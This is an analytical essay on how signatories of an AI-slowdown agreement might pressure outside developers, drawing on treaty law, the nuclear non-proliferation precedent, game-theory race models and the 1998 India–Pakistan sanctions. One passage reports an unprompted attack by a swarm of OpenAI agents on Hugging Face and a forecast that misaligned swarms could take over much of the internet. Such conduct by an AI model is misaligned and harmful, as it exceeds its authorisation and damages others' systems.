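# Pressuring AI developers outside a safety agreement to pause or accept limits

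## What it means to pressure an AI developer outside an agreement

At the end of 2026, some developers of the most capable AI models say they will slow down, others are carrying on, and no treaty limits any of them. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had put off training its next model until at least January. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far machine intelligence should exceed human intelligence, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had already distanced Meta from a joint slowdown in September. Companies also kept releasing new models. At Thanksgiving, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his weekly commentary, *AI #196*, that Google had a new one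 out and OpenAI had released two. Siegler (2026) wrote in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that no formal agreement to pause or slow down existed. In the autumn there were steps towards a US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents and a voluntary White House accord with leading American developers, but no binding limit on training.

If some of these companies or some governments signed an agreement to slow or limit advanced AI, they would soon ask those who had not signed to pause, accept limits or join. This pressure might slow the competition. It might also make the others hurry, or be so burdensome to apply that the agreement falls apart.

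A *member* is a state or company that has accepted the agreement under discussion. An *outsider* is a state or company that is able to do the restricted work and has not accepted the agreement. A country with no developers and no large data centres is not an outsider, because it has nothing to stop. A *demand without membership* is a call for an outsider to stop or limit an activity, whether or not it joins the agreement. *Acceleration* means that an outsider speeds up the restricted work in response to pressure. *Defection* means that a member breaks or leaves the agreement; an outsider that trains a larger model is not defecting, because it never promised not to.

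Who counts as an outsider depends on the agreement. Amodei, the most prominent advocate of a slowdown, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His company would be an outsider under the much stricter draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence.

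### Three different requests

Members can ask an outsider to stop a specific activity immediately, such as a training run or a test. The outsider signs nothing and can start again when it likes. The request itself doesn't give it a vote on the rules or a right to inspect anyone else's work.

Pressure can also mean asking a developer to accept particular limits without joining the agreement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a suitable rule from Amodei's proposals for American law. A developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for safety work. A foreign government could impose the same wait on its own developers without joining the agreement. Unlike a one-off pause, such a rule would stay in force, and someone would have to check compliance.

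A developer that joins the agreement must accept all of its terms, including duties it may dislike and any inspections the members have agreed on. In return, it normally gets a say in how the rules change and is entitled to the other members' compliance.

How strict the rules are is separate from whether a developer joins the agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* gives Amodei's ranking of the agreements governments might reach, from easiest to hardest to get. The easiest is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as helping someone make biological weapons. Next come testing models before release and then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop improved versions of themselves with little or no human help. The hardest is a general slowdown or pause. Amodei defends the speed limit by arguing that going from extremely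 fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". An outsider could accept any of these limits by joining the agreement or while remaining outside it.

Reports that a country "refused to pause" often leave out which request it refused. A government might refuse to join an agreement because the terms would confirm a rival's lead, yet still follow a testing rule. Another might join a weak agreement and go on training as before. Counting signatures would make the first a failure and the second a success, but would show little about how either country develops AI.

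### Why outsiders matter

A *race* here means competition in which each developer takes less care or moves faster because it fears being overtaken or hopes to win. A developer outside the agreement adds to members' fear of being overtaken. Members who hold back lose time, customers and perhaps a military advantage to any developer that does not, and the more they lose, the more reason they have to defect.

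According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that pausing training in September hurt its competitive position. It proposes a common rulebook so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Although a company that has just slowed down has every reason to want its rivals slowed too, the disadvantage is real.

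Outsiders also matter for safety, regardless of who is ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) bases its case for slowing partly on an incident in the summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet. This is one executive's forecast, but if it is even roughly right, one careless developer could harm everyone, including the agreement's members.

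The two concerns apply to different outside developers. A developer two years behind can be left alone for some time if the worry is being overtaken, but if the worry is an accident, it matters as soon as its models are capable enough to cause one, however capable the leaders' models are by then.

### Why a developer stays out

Some outsiders do not believe in the risk. Others, like Zuckerberg, do not believe that it calls for an agreement. He wrote that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and faces "significant liability" if its models do harm. He added that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months for safety and security reasons without first calling on everyone else to do the same, ABC News reported. A developer can hold this view and take safety seriously, but the view does not account for harm too large for any company to pay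 for, where liability stops working as a restraint.

Others hope to win. Companies want the market, and states also want security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes countries as having a growing stake in the most capable systems. The White House does not want to lose the American edge over China, as the Los Angeles Times notes, and this has so far counted against restraint.

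A developer that accepts the danger and has little hope of winning may still stay out of the agreement because it distrusts the members. It cannot easily see whether they are keeping their own promises, and it may suspect that the agreement exists to hold it back. Amodei's plan could raise this suspicion. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. There is a case for doing both, but an official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that people who intend to stay ahead are asking China to slow down.

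A related complaint is that the terms are unfair, even if everyone keeps them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, made this objection to Amodei's plan. He said a handful of powerful labs in one country would set the standards and the speed for everyone, protected by a waiver from antitrust law. A rule that freezes everyone where they stand would seem unfair in a similar way to developers who are behind.

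The last motive is free-riding. A free-rider believes in the danger and wants the agreement to succeed, but wants others to make the sacrifices. It benefits from the lower risk and picks up the customers that members give up. This motive is hard to detect because no government or company admits to it. A free-rider will say that it doubts the evidence or dislikes the terms, and members who believe this may spend years improving terms that were never its reason for staying out.

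### What the law allows

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a "third State" (one that is not a party to it) without that state's consent. The scholarly commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* derives the rule from the sovereignty and independence of states. The rule is older than the convention and binds the United States and India as customary law, though neither has ratified the convention.

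Article 35 allows an outsider to take on a single duty without becoming a party. The parties must intend the provision to create that duty, and the outsider must accept it expressly and in writing. After that, Article 37 normally prevents either side from revoking or changing the duty without the other's agreement. An outsider can also accept limits without joining by making a separate agreement with the members. It cannot become a party to only part of a treaty unless the treaty permits this or the other contracting states agree (Article 17).

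As an exception, a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes customary law, which Article 38 does not rule out. Custom usually requires wide and settled practice among states, and there is none yet on training AI models.

Members therefore have to influence outsiders by other means. The UN Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China each hold a veto, so the Council cannot bind either of the two leading AI powers against its will. Members can refuse to trade with an outsider, as far as their own trade agreements allow, or offer it something in exchange for restraint. They can also try to damage its reputation. Some might threaten or use force, which the UN Charter forbids except in self-defence or when the Council has authorised it. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention also makes a treaty void if it was obtained by unlawful threats or force.

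Companies are in a different position because a government can bind them by statute whether they consent or not. Amodei argues that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He also wants regulators to be able to block a dangerous training run as well as a release (Diario TI). Governments also control resources that developers need. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute has suggested restricting the electricity and water that data centres use, though she considers a coordinated slowdown highly unrealistic in the present state of the world.

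A state that joins an agreement is responsible for stopping companies on its territory from continuing forbidden work. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. Companies are harder to reach when their home government has not joined. A US law does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou, and pressuring that laboratory in practice means pressuring the Chinese government.

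### The nuclear treaty as a precedent

The longest experience of dealing with states outside an agreement comes from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which nearly every state has joined. Five members count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They are the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, members that have this technology promise to cooperate with them, and the five agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Each non-nuclear member also gains some confidence that its neighbours have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

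Inspectors check that promise. The non-nuclear members accept *safeguards*, under which they declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the agency checks those declarations against what it finds on site. These are called *full-scope safeguards* because they cover all of a country's nuclear material, not only what it has imported. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept them.

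Four nuclear-armed states are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. India has always objected to the treaty's division of members into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Because India first tested a weapon in 1974, after the treaty's cut-off date, it could join only by giving up its weapons, so asking it to join is very different from asking it to accept limits. Pakistan has long tied its position to India's, and Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea, by contrast, is a defector. It joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, though some states still dispute that the withdrawal was valid. France and China, two of the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, also stayed out for more than twenty years before joining in 1992.

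AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect almost every comparison, and the first difference is money. Nuclear weapons earn no income, and inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring it. The AI model that customers pay for may be the same one that worries experts. Members of an agreement would give up income every month, and an outsider would collect some of it. Even OpenAI, in the essay that proposes limits, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

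Private companies also do most AI development. The states that negotiated the NPT controlled their own weapons programmes, whereas a government that signs an AI treaty must first make its companies obey. But companies can make promises to each other before any government acts, and their staff, customers and investors can pressure them.

Unlike plutonium, a trained model can be copied, and anyone who steals the file that holds it has the model. A developer that is behind can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique known as *distillation*, and so gain part of the leader's progress without repeating the work. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no equivalent check for models. Chips and data centres are easier to track because they are bulky and expensive, so many proposals for control begin with them.

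It isn't settled what AI inspectors should measure, whereas nuclear inspectors account for material in kilograms. OpenAI suggests basing thresholds on *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, together with other tests. Amodei would rather set thresholds by what models can do than cap the computing power that goes into them.

An agreement on AI may also have to work much faster than the NPT did. The NPT took nearly two years to enter into force after it opened for signature, and its members had decades to adjust their response to the states outside it. Amodei's fears about agent swarms involve a timescale of months. An approach that took twenty years to win over an outsider, as happened with France and China, could count as a success for the NPT but come far too late for an agreement on AI.

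The treaties on chemical weapons and on the ozone layer are closer to AI on the first two points, commercial value and private producers, because both dealt with substances that companies made and sold at a profit.

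## When pressure makes an outsider stop and when it makes it speed up

Whether an outsider makes plutonium, refrigerant gas or AI models, pressure works by changing what it expects if it carries on and what it expects if it stops. Let *V* be what the outsider expects to gain by continuing, *P* the penalty that members threaten, *a* the chance of the penalty if it continues, *b* the chance of the penalty even if it stops, and *B* any reward for stopping. Continuing is then worth *V* − *aP*, and stopping is worth *B* − *bP*. Stopping pays only if

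*V* < (*a* − *b*)*P* + *B*

Suppose *V* is 50, *P* is 100 and there is no reward. The outsider puts the chance of the penalty at 0.7 if it continues and 0.1 if it stops, so the right-hand side is 60 and it stops. If it then comes to think that members may well find some other reason to punish it after it stops, and *b* rises to 0.4, the right-hand side falls to 30 and it continues. It does so even though the threatened penalty is the same and members are just as likely to impose it if the outsider continues.

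They could raise the penalty instead, but *P* would have to exceed 166 to match the effect of a better promise with *P* at 100. If *a* and *b* are equal, no penalty is large enough. If the outsider thinks that stopping would leave it weaker and so more exposed, *b* is larger than *a*, and every increase in the penalty gives it more reason to carry on. Both values depend on what the outsider believes, so members may sincerely intend to lift their sanctions and still face an outsider that puts *b* at 0.4.

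An outsider may also be able to speed up. Suppose that doing so lowers its payoff by 15 but lets it finish before members have organised, which cuts the chance of the penalty from 0.7 to 0.3. Speeding up is then worth 50 − 30 − 15, or 5. Continuing at the old pace is worth −20, and stopping is worth −10 even with *b* at 0.1. So a threat that would stop an outsider unable to speed up makes this one speed up. A reward of 20 for stopping would raise the value of stopping to 10, and the outsider would then stop.

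### Why a threat needs an assurance

Writers on nuclear strategy have long recognized the importance of *b*. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "One more step and I shoot" can deter someone only if it carries the unspoken promise "And if you stop I won't". A person who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. An enemy who believes that an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do the unwanted thing, and to do it sooner. An *assurance* is a believable promise that the penalty will not fall, or will end, if the target complies. In the inequality, it is whatever keeps *b* low.

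Assurances are easy to give in deterrence, which aims to prevent an act that has not begun. Each day that the other side holds back and is not attacked confirms the promise. Schelling coined the word *compellence* for threats meant to make someone act or change course, and he thought threats meant to stop something already under way were much like these. Most demands on AI developers are of this last kind, because the training has already begun.

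Compellence needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. The target also needs to know how much it has to do. This can be simple for a discrete activity such as spy flights over a border, where the demand is to stop entirely, but support for insurgents is harder to define and observe. A demand not to start a particular training run is like the one about flights. A demand to slow down the automation of AI research is more like the one about insurgents, and a developer that wanted to comply might not know when it had done enough.

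The promise is also harder to believe. Someone who moves back a mile under threat wants to know that they won't then be told to move back another, and little besides a long record of kept promises can show this in advance. An outsider that accepts a six-month pause has the same worry about being told to extend it.

Members must also be able to end the penalty when the target complies. If compliance means months of good behaviour, they also need to be able to restart the penalty, or to hold something as security in the meantime. A suspension of chip sales meets both conditions because members can lift it and reimpose it.

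Schelling gives a case in which nearly all the conditions favored pressure. In June 1945 French forces under de Gaulle were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, the demand had a clear end point, and withdrawal would bring the supplies back. France gave way. But France was also an ally, and its government called the valley a minor frontier adjustment, so *V* was small.

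With AI, members may be unable to tell whether an outsider has stopped training. They will then sometimes miss a violation, which lowers *a*, and sometimes punish an outsider that has complied, which raises *b*. Poor inspection therefore weakens both the threat of punishment and the assurance that complying will avoid it. An outsider that wants the penalty lifted may have to show members more of its work than it would like.

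### How a demand can raise the value of continuing

The analysis so far has held *V* fixed while members adjusted the penalty. In practice the demand itself may change *V*, partly because the outsider can learn something about the technology from it. A government that saw advanced AI as just another industry may reconsider when foreign powers threaten sanctions over it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the idea of an American crash programme to build superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe that a state has a motive to race only once it understands what such a system might do. They also point out that American advocates give China and Russia good reason to worry. One of their examples is Amodei, who had called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority".

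The terms can also frighten an outsider. If it is two years behind when a halt begins, it may see the halt as an order to stay two years behind permanently, and the more decisive it thinks the technology is, the more it will sacrifice to avoid that. In the worked example, raising *V* from 50 to 65 makes the outsider continue even when *b* is 0.1.

Pride and concern for reputation can also make it harder for a government to back down. Schelling suggests that by 1958 the United States may have regretted its commitment to Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast held by Chiang Kai-shek's government. But Communist China's military pressure on the island made any withdrawal look like a retreat under duress, which made it harder for the United States to leave. A government already considering slowing its AI programme for its own reasons could be similarly stuck after a public ultimatum. These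 effects are all hard to quantify, but they all raise *V*, and a private request for an even-handed limit should trigger them less than a public demand to freeze.

The effect of members' own restraint is less clear. If they have really slowed down, the outsider has less reason to fear being overtaken, but it also has a better chance of winning. Which of these matters more depends on what winning is worth, and the answer differs considerably between two models of the race.

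### Racing carelessly, or not racing at all

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, which it assumes will transform the world. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. When *μ* is high, capability therefore matters much more to the outcome than skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

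In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth the safety level times *e*. But with *n* teams, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. The two effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that is above 1. More teams or more enmity lowers this level.

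For *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information makes things worse because it lets teams see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win at all, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. As an exception to the result about numbers, extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats many others. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and a little over 1% with five.

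In this model, an outsider that stops usually lowers the risk because one fewer team is competing. Pressure that fails may raise the risk by increasing enmity. Among five teams that know nothing about capabilities, the risk is 20% when enmity (*e*) is 0.5 and 60% when it is 1. The finding on information counts against inspections less than it seems to, because it concerns knowledge of who is ahead. An inspection could in principle show whether a developer is keeping to a limit without showing how good its next model will be.

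The teams cannot decline to race, but Katzke and Futerman start with whether to race at all. For the sake of argument, they accept racing advocates' beliefs that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that under these assumptions, a race gives a rival reason to attack before the project is complete. It also encourages developers to rush a system powerful enough to defeat any army, including its owner's. And whoever controlled that system would have enough power at home to end a democracy.

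If so, a government's first choice is that nobody builds it, and it races only if it expects others to. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. In the paper's illustration each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other side 0. (The printed table has to be read with the column player's payoff first; in the usual order, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.)

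With these payoffs, an outsider that races while members hold back gets 2 instead of the 10 it would get by stopping, so *V* is −8. If members are secretly racing, *V* is 1. If the outsider's confidence that members are holding back is *p*, *V* averages 1 − 9*p*, which is negative once *p* passes 11%. The outsider then stops even without a penalty, but it needs evidence from members about their own conduct. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would need little enforcement.

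If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival is 12 instead of 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *V* becomes 1 + *p*, which is always positive and grows as the outsider becomes surer that members are keeping their word. Members' restraint, which would persuade the outsider to stop in a trust dilemma, here tempts it to keep racing.

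The dispute therefore depends on whether being the only one with the technology is a prize or a danger. The paper's case for danger is strong on its own assumptions, but an outsider may not share them, and some developers stay out because they don't believe in the risk. The paper also gives an example in which a government builds despite the danger. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it does not, and it will build if it considers a rival's victory at least as bad as losing control. The argument also doesn't extend to AI in general, because the paper says that military and civilian uses there are nearly indistinguishable and arms control is unlikely to work. For a company selling better models every few months, the gain from a rival's restraint looks much closer to 12 than to 2.

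A little experimental evidence addresses whether one developer's restraint reassures its rivals or tempts them to speed up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe one moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's private risk of a setback if it won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

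The study confirmed neither of its preregistered predictions. Players whose maximum risk was 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those whose maximum was 60%, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the state of the race did predict them. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just made one. Players tended to play safer when ahead and take more risks when behind, though this result was statistically fragile and did not hold for players who had just chosen the unsafe option themselves.

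These results are mildly encouraging for members. Outsiders who can see members' restraint may be more likely to copy it than exploit it, and a greater risk to itself may matter less to a developer than seeing a rival pull ahead. But the players were individuals in a short game, and nobody demanded that they stop. The findings also come from an unplanned analysis and need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

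### Punishing the careless and rewarding the careful

Neither the race model nor the trust dilemma includes penalties. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues have added them using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating the best move. They start from the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where developers compete over many rounds for a large final prize and share the market along the way in proportion to their speed. Safe developers pay for safety precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones skip the precautions and move at a higher speed, *s*, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains.

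The outcome depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5). If the risk is above 78% (1 − 1/(3*s*)), developers learn to be safe on their own. If it is below 33% (1 − 1/*s*), fast, unsafe work is better for everyone in the model. Between those figures, everyone would gain from safety, but unsafe developers spread because they beat safe ones to the prize. Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move sustains cooperation in many other games but does not help here.

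*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who can slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of their own speed. In practice this might mean reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Where safe behaviour would not prevail without intervention, punishment generally reduces unsafe behaviour, even when the punisher loses as much speed as the target. When both lose the same amount, the strongest punishment works best, and at the extreme it brings both developers to a standstill.

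Punishment does damage when the risk is low. If it is effective and takes little from the punisher, punishers drive out fast developers whose work the model counts as beneficial. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards, in which a safe developer helps another safe one move faster by sharing knowledge or staff, don't have this drawback. But they are usually weaker, and they improve safety only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. Developers that give rewards also remain rare, because a safe developer does better by taking help and giving none. Han and colleagues advise strong penalties where a high risk is clear early on, and rewards where the size of the risk is still unknown.

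Over-regulation is probably a smaller worry for AI than the model suggests, because the model assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If an accident could harm everyone, a risk well below 33% may justify slowing down. But the models also make punishment look more effective than it is. The penalty arrives only after an unsafe round, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and the models assume the assurance that Schelling found so hard to give. The target also never retaliates or works faster because it expects a penalty, though these are the responses that members most need to know about.

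*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) describes a different approach, in which pairs of developers can promise each other to work safely and are punished only for breaking that promise. This makes sense as a way to hold members to their commitments, but it does little about outsiders because developers who never promised anything aren't punished.

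### Why rivals give up less than friends

Real targets of sanctions have a history with the governments that impose them. Drezner (1999) argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* that targets consider future disputes as well as the immediate harm. A target that expects many more disputes with the same government fears that conceding will give that government something of value and make the target look like a country that yields. It will endure considerable harm to avoid this. A friendly target expects few further disputes and mostly considers what it stands to lose in the current one.

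The same expectation makes governments keener to sanction rivals, which creates a paradox. They sanction adversaries readily but gain little. They hesitate to sanction allies, and do so only when it would hurt the ally much more than themselves, but then they often win large concessions. Between adversaries, Drezner predicts moderate concessions where sanctions hurt the target far more than the sender, and minor ones where the gap is small.

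The United Nations sanctions on Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait in 1990 had broader support than any before them and cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but Iraq still refused to leave Kuwait. Far lighter pressure from one country worked on Israel. A year after the invasion, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees over new Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Yitzhak Shamir's government refused to freeze the settlements and lost the election of June 1992, and its successor agreed to the freeze.

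Future conflict may not explain all of this contrast. Drezner himself notes that after the war, those applying the sanctions also wanted Saddam Hussein gone, though they did not say so formally. A ruler who thinks the sanctions will last until he falls puts *b* close to *a*, and no penalty will persuade him to comply. Between enemies, missing assurances and the fear of later disputes go together, so it is hard to tell from such cases which one made the sanctions fail. The book tests the argument more widely, using statistical data and Russia's dealings with its neighbours after 1991.

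Drezner's point implies that stopping brings the outsider a further loss, which adds to *V* and depends on who is asking. An American ally and an American rival could face the same limit and the same penalty, and only the ally might accept. The rival's added loss would be smaller if the request came from a body that includes some of its friends.

### What each response would look like

An outsider is most likely to comply when members ask it to stop one identifiable activity that they can observe, when it depends on them for something it cannot soon replace, and when they have lifted past penalties on time. Friends should comply more often than rivals. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that successful threats should mostly work before anyone imposes sanctions, so much compliance may happen quietly. The sign to look for is a change of plan, such as postponing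 a training run the outsider had paid for or leaving idle the chips it had ordered. If an outsider only agrees not to do something it had no means of doing, it has not responded to pressure.

An outsider will probably carry on if the demand is vague or the penalty unlikely. It may protest loudly, or praise the agreement in public, without changing its budget, hiring or release dates. Commercial developers are likely to respond this way, because the income from the next model is large and a foreign government's disapproval does them little harm.

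Pressure will make an outsider speed up only if it can go faster and thinks either that finishing early will protect it or that the penalty will come whatever it does. A long gap between announcing a penalty and imposing it is especially risky because it gives the outsider both a reason to hurry and time to do so. The outsider would probably stockpile chips before the cut-off, start training runs earlier, shorten safety tests and hide work. Almost every developer is spending more, so higher spending alone is weak evidence that pressure made the outsider speed up. A better test is to compare what the outsider does with what it planned before the demand, and with what similar developers do when they receive no demand.

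Members must also choose whether to hold back or race. They have to be able to sustain the pressure on an outsider until it works, and in the models of Han and colleagues every punisher loses speed. If one member sells most of the chips that the others want withheld, it bears most of the cost and has the strongest reason to cheat. Members are more likely to defect if they can see the outsider continuing its development. In Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a member that is certain its rival is racing gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing too, so even a government that would much rather nobody built the technology will defect. Before that, members would probably request exemptions, sell through third countries and complain that others were not doing their share.

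## Demands to suspend nuclear work: India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran

Three nuclear disputes in which the UN Security Council told governments to stop provide a rough test of these expectations. India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT when the Council made its demand in 1998. North Korea had joined and left before the Council told it to return in 2006. Iran was, and still is, a member. The Council told it, also in 2006, to suspend work that its government claimed as a right under the treaty.

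### India and Pakistan: no more tests, many more weapons

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. For the next two weeks other governments tried to keep Pakistan from testing its own, and Bill Clinton offered its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, military and economic aid if he held back. Pakistan tested on 28 May. The next day the Security Council urged both countries not to test again, as Kyodo's *Text of U.N. Security Council resolution on N-tests* (1998) records, but Pakistan tested again on 30 May.

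On 6 June the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172. The text, given in the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998), uses milder verbs for the larger requests. The Council *demanded* that India and Pakistan stop testing. It *called upon* them to stop developing nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, and to stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for bombs. It *urged* them to join the NPT and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), a 1996 treaty against all nuclear explosions, "without delay and without conditions". Because the Council also repeated that neither could count as a nuclear-weapon state, joining the NPT would have meant disarming. The resolution contained no sanctions. Sergey Lavrov, speaking for Russia, pointed this out and called the sanctions some countries had already imposed unjustified.

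India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, answered in parliament two days later. He called the demand not to test "redundant", since India had already declared a voluntary moratorium, and the call to end its weapons and missile programmes "unacceptable". He was willing to discuss making the moratorium legally binding. Pakistan's representative at the UN objected that nobody can enforce a treaty on states that never accepted it. The Acronym Institute's *6 June Security Council Resolution, 8 June Indian Response* (1998) contains both replies. Pakistan declared its own moratorium on 11 June.

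Individual governments imposed the penalties. An American law, the Glenn Amendment, obliged Clinton to cut off most aid, arms sales, government-backed credit and exports of sensitive technology, and to oppose loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999) reports that the other G7 countries also opposed most of those loans, and that Japan cancelled $1.2 billion of development loans to India. The law had a serious defect as a way to force compliance, because Congress had included no procedure for lifting the sanctions. At first, Clinton therefore could not promise either country anything in return for complying.

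Congress soon gave Clinton that power, though not because India or Pakistan had complied. Rennack (2002), in *India and Pakistan*, describes how the United States lifted the sanctions in stages. In July 1998 Congress exempted farm credits so that American wheat growers could sell at auctions where Pakistan was a large buyer. In October it let the president waive many of the other sanctions for a year, and Clinton did so within weeks. In October 1999 it made the waiver power permanent and extended it to all the sanctions. George W. Bush removed the rest on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, because he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and had to treat India equally.

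Meanwhile, Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state, was negotiating with Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that December. They met 14 times (Brookings, 2012). Talbott began with five conditions for lifting the sanctions, and the Arms Control Association's *The 1998 Indian and Pakistani Nuclear Tests* lists signing the CTBT first. He also wanted a halt to making bomb material, restraint over missiles and tighter export controls. In September 1998 both India and Pakistan said they were ready to sign the CTBT, but neither has done so. Clinton eased most of the sanctions in November without waiting for a signature. When the negotiators met afterwards, the Indian side barely acknowledged the gesture, complained about the remaining sanctions and put off missile restraint indefinitely. Then, in October 1999, the US Senate voted against ratifying the CTBT, which made it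 hard for the US to keep pressing others to join. An Arms Control Association review of Talbott's memoir concludes that he met none of his main goals. Talbott himself has said that India won, as Rediff's *India won diplomatic duel with US* (2004) reported.

Pakistan suffered far more from the sanctions than India did. India's net capital inflow in one quarter was about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, or roughly 1% of its GDP, and it raised almost as much by selling bonds to Indians abroad. Pakistan had been counting on $1.2 billion of IMF credit. When the United States and its partners blocked the money, Pakistan's foreign currency reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November. Despite the greater harm, Pakistan conceded only about as much as India. Its government said that the issue was security, not status, and that it would not disarm next to an armed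 India. The harm also made the sanctions harder to keep up, since Washington didn't want a nuclear-armed country to go bankrupt. The November waiver let American officials support IMF lending to Pakistan again. Morrow and Carriere decline to judge whether the sanctions could have changed policy, because the sanctions ended too soon to be a good test.

The threat of sanctions may have made the tests more popular. Peter Lavoy, then a counterproliferation official at the Pentagon, wrote that defying it "only spurred the nationalist fervor" in both countries. In April 1999, ten months after the resolution, India and Pakistan each flight-tested a new ballistic missile. Neither has joined the NPT, but India still obtained an exemption from nuclear trade rules in 2008. In the early 2000s, outside estimates gave each country a few dozen warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute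 (SIPRI) estimated that India had about 180 and Pakistan about 170 in January 2025.

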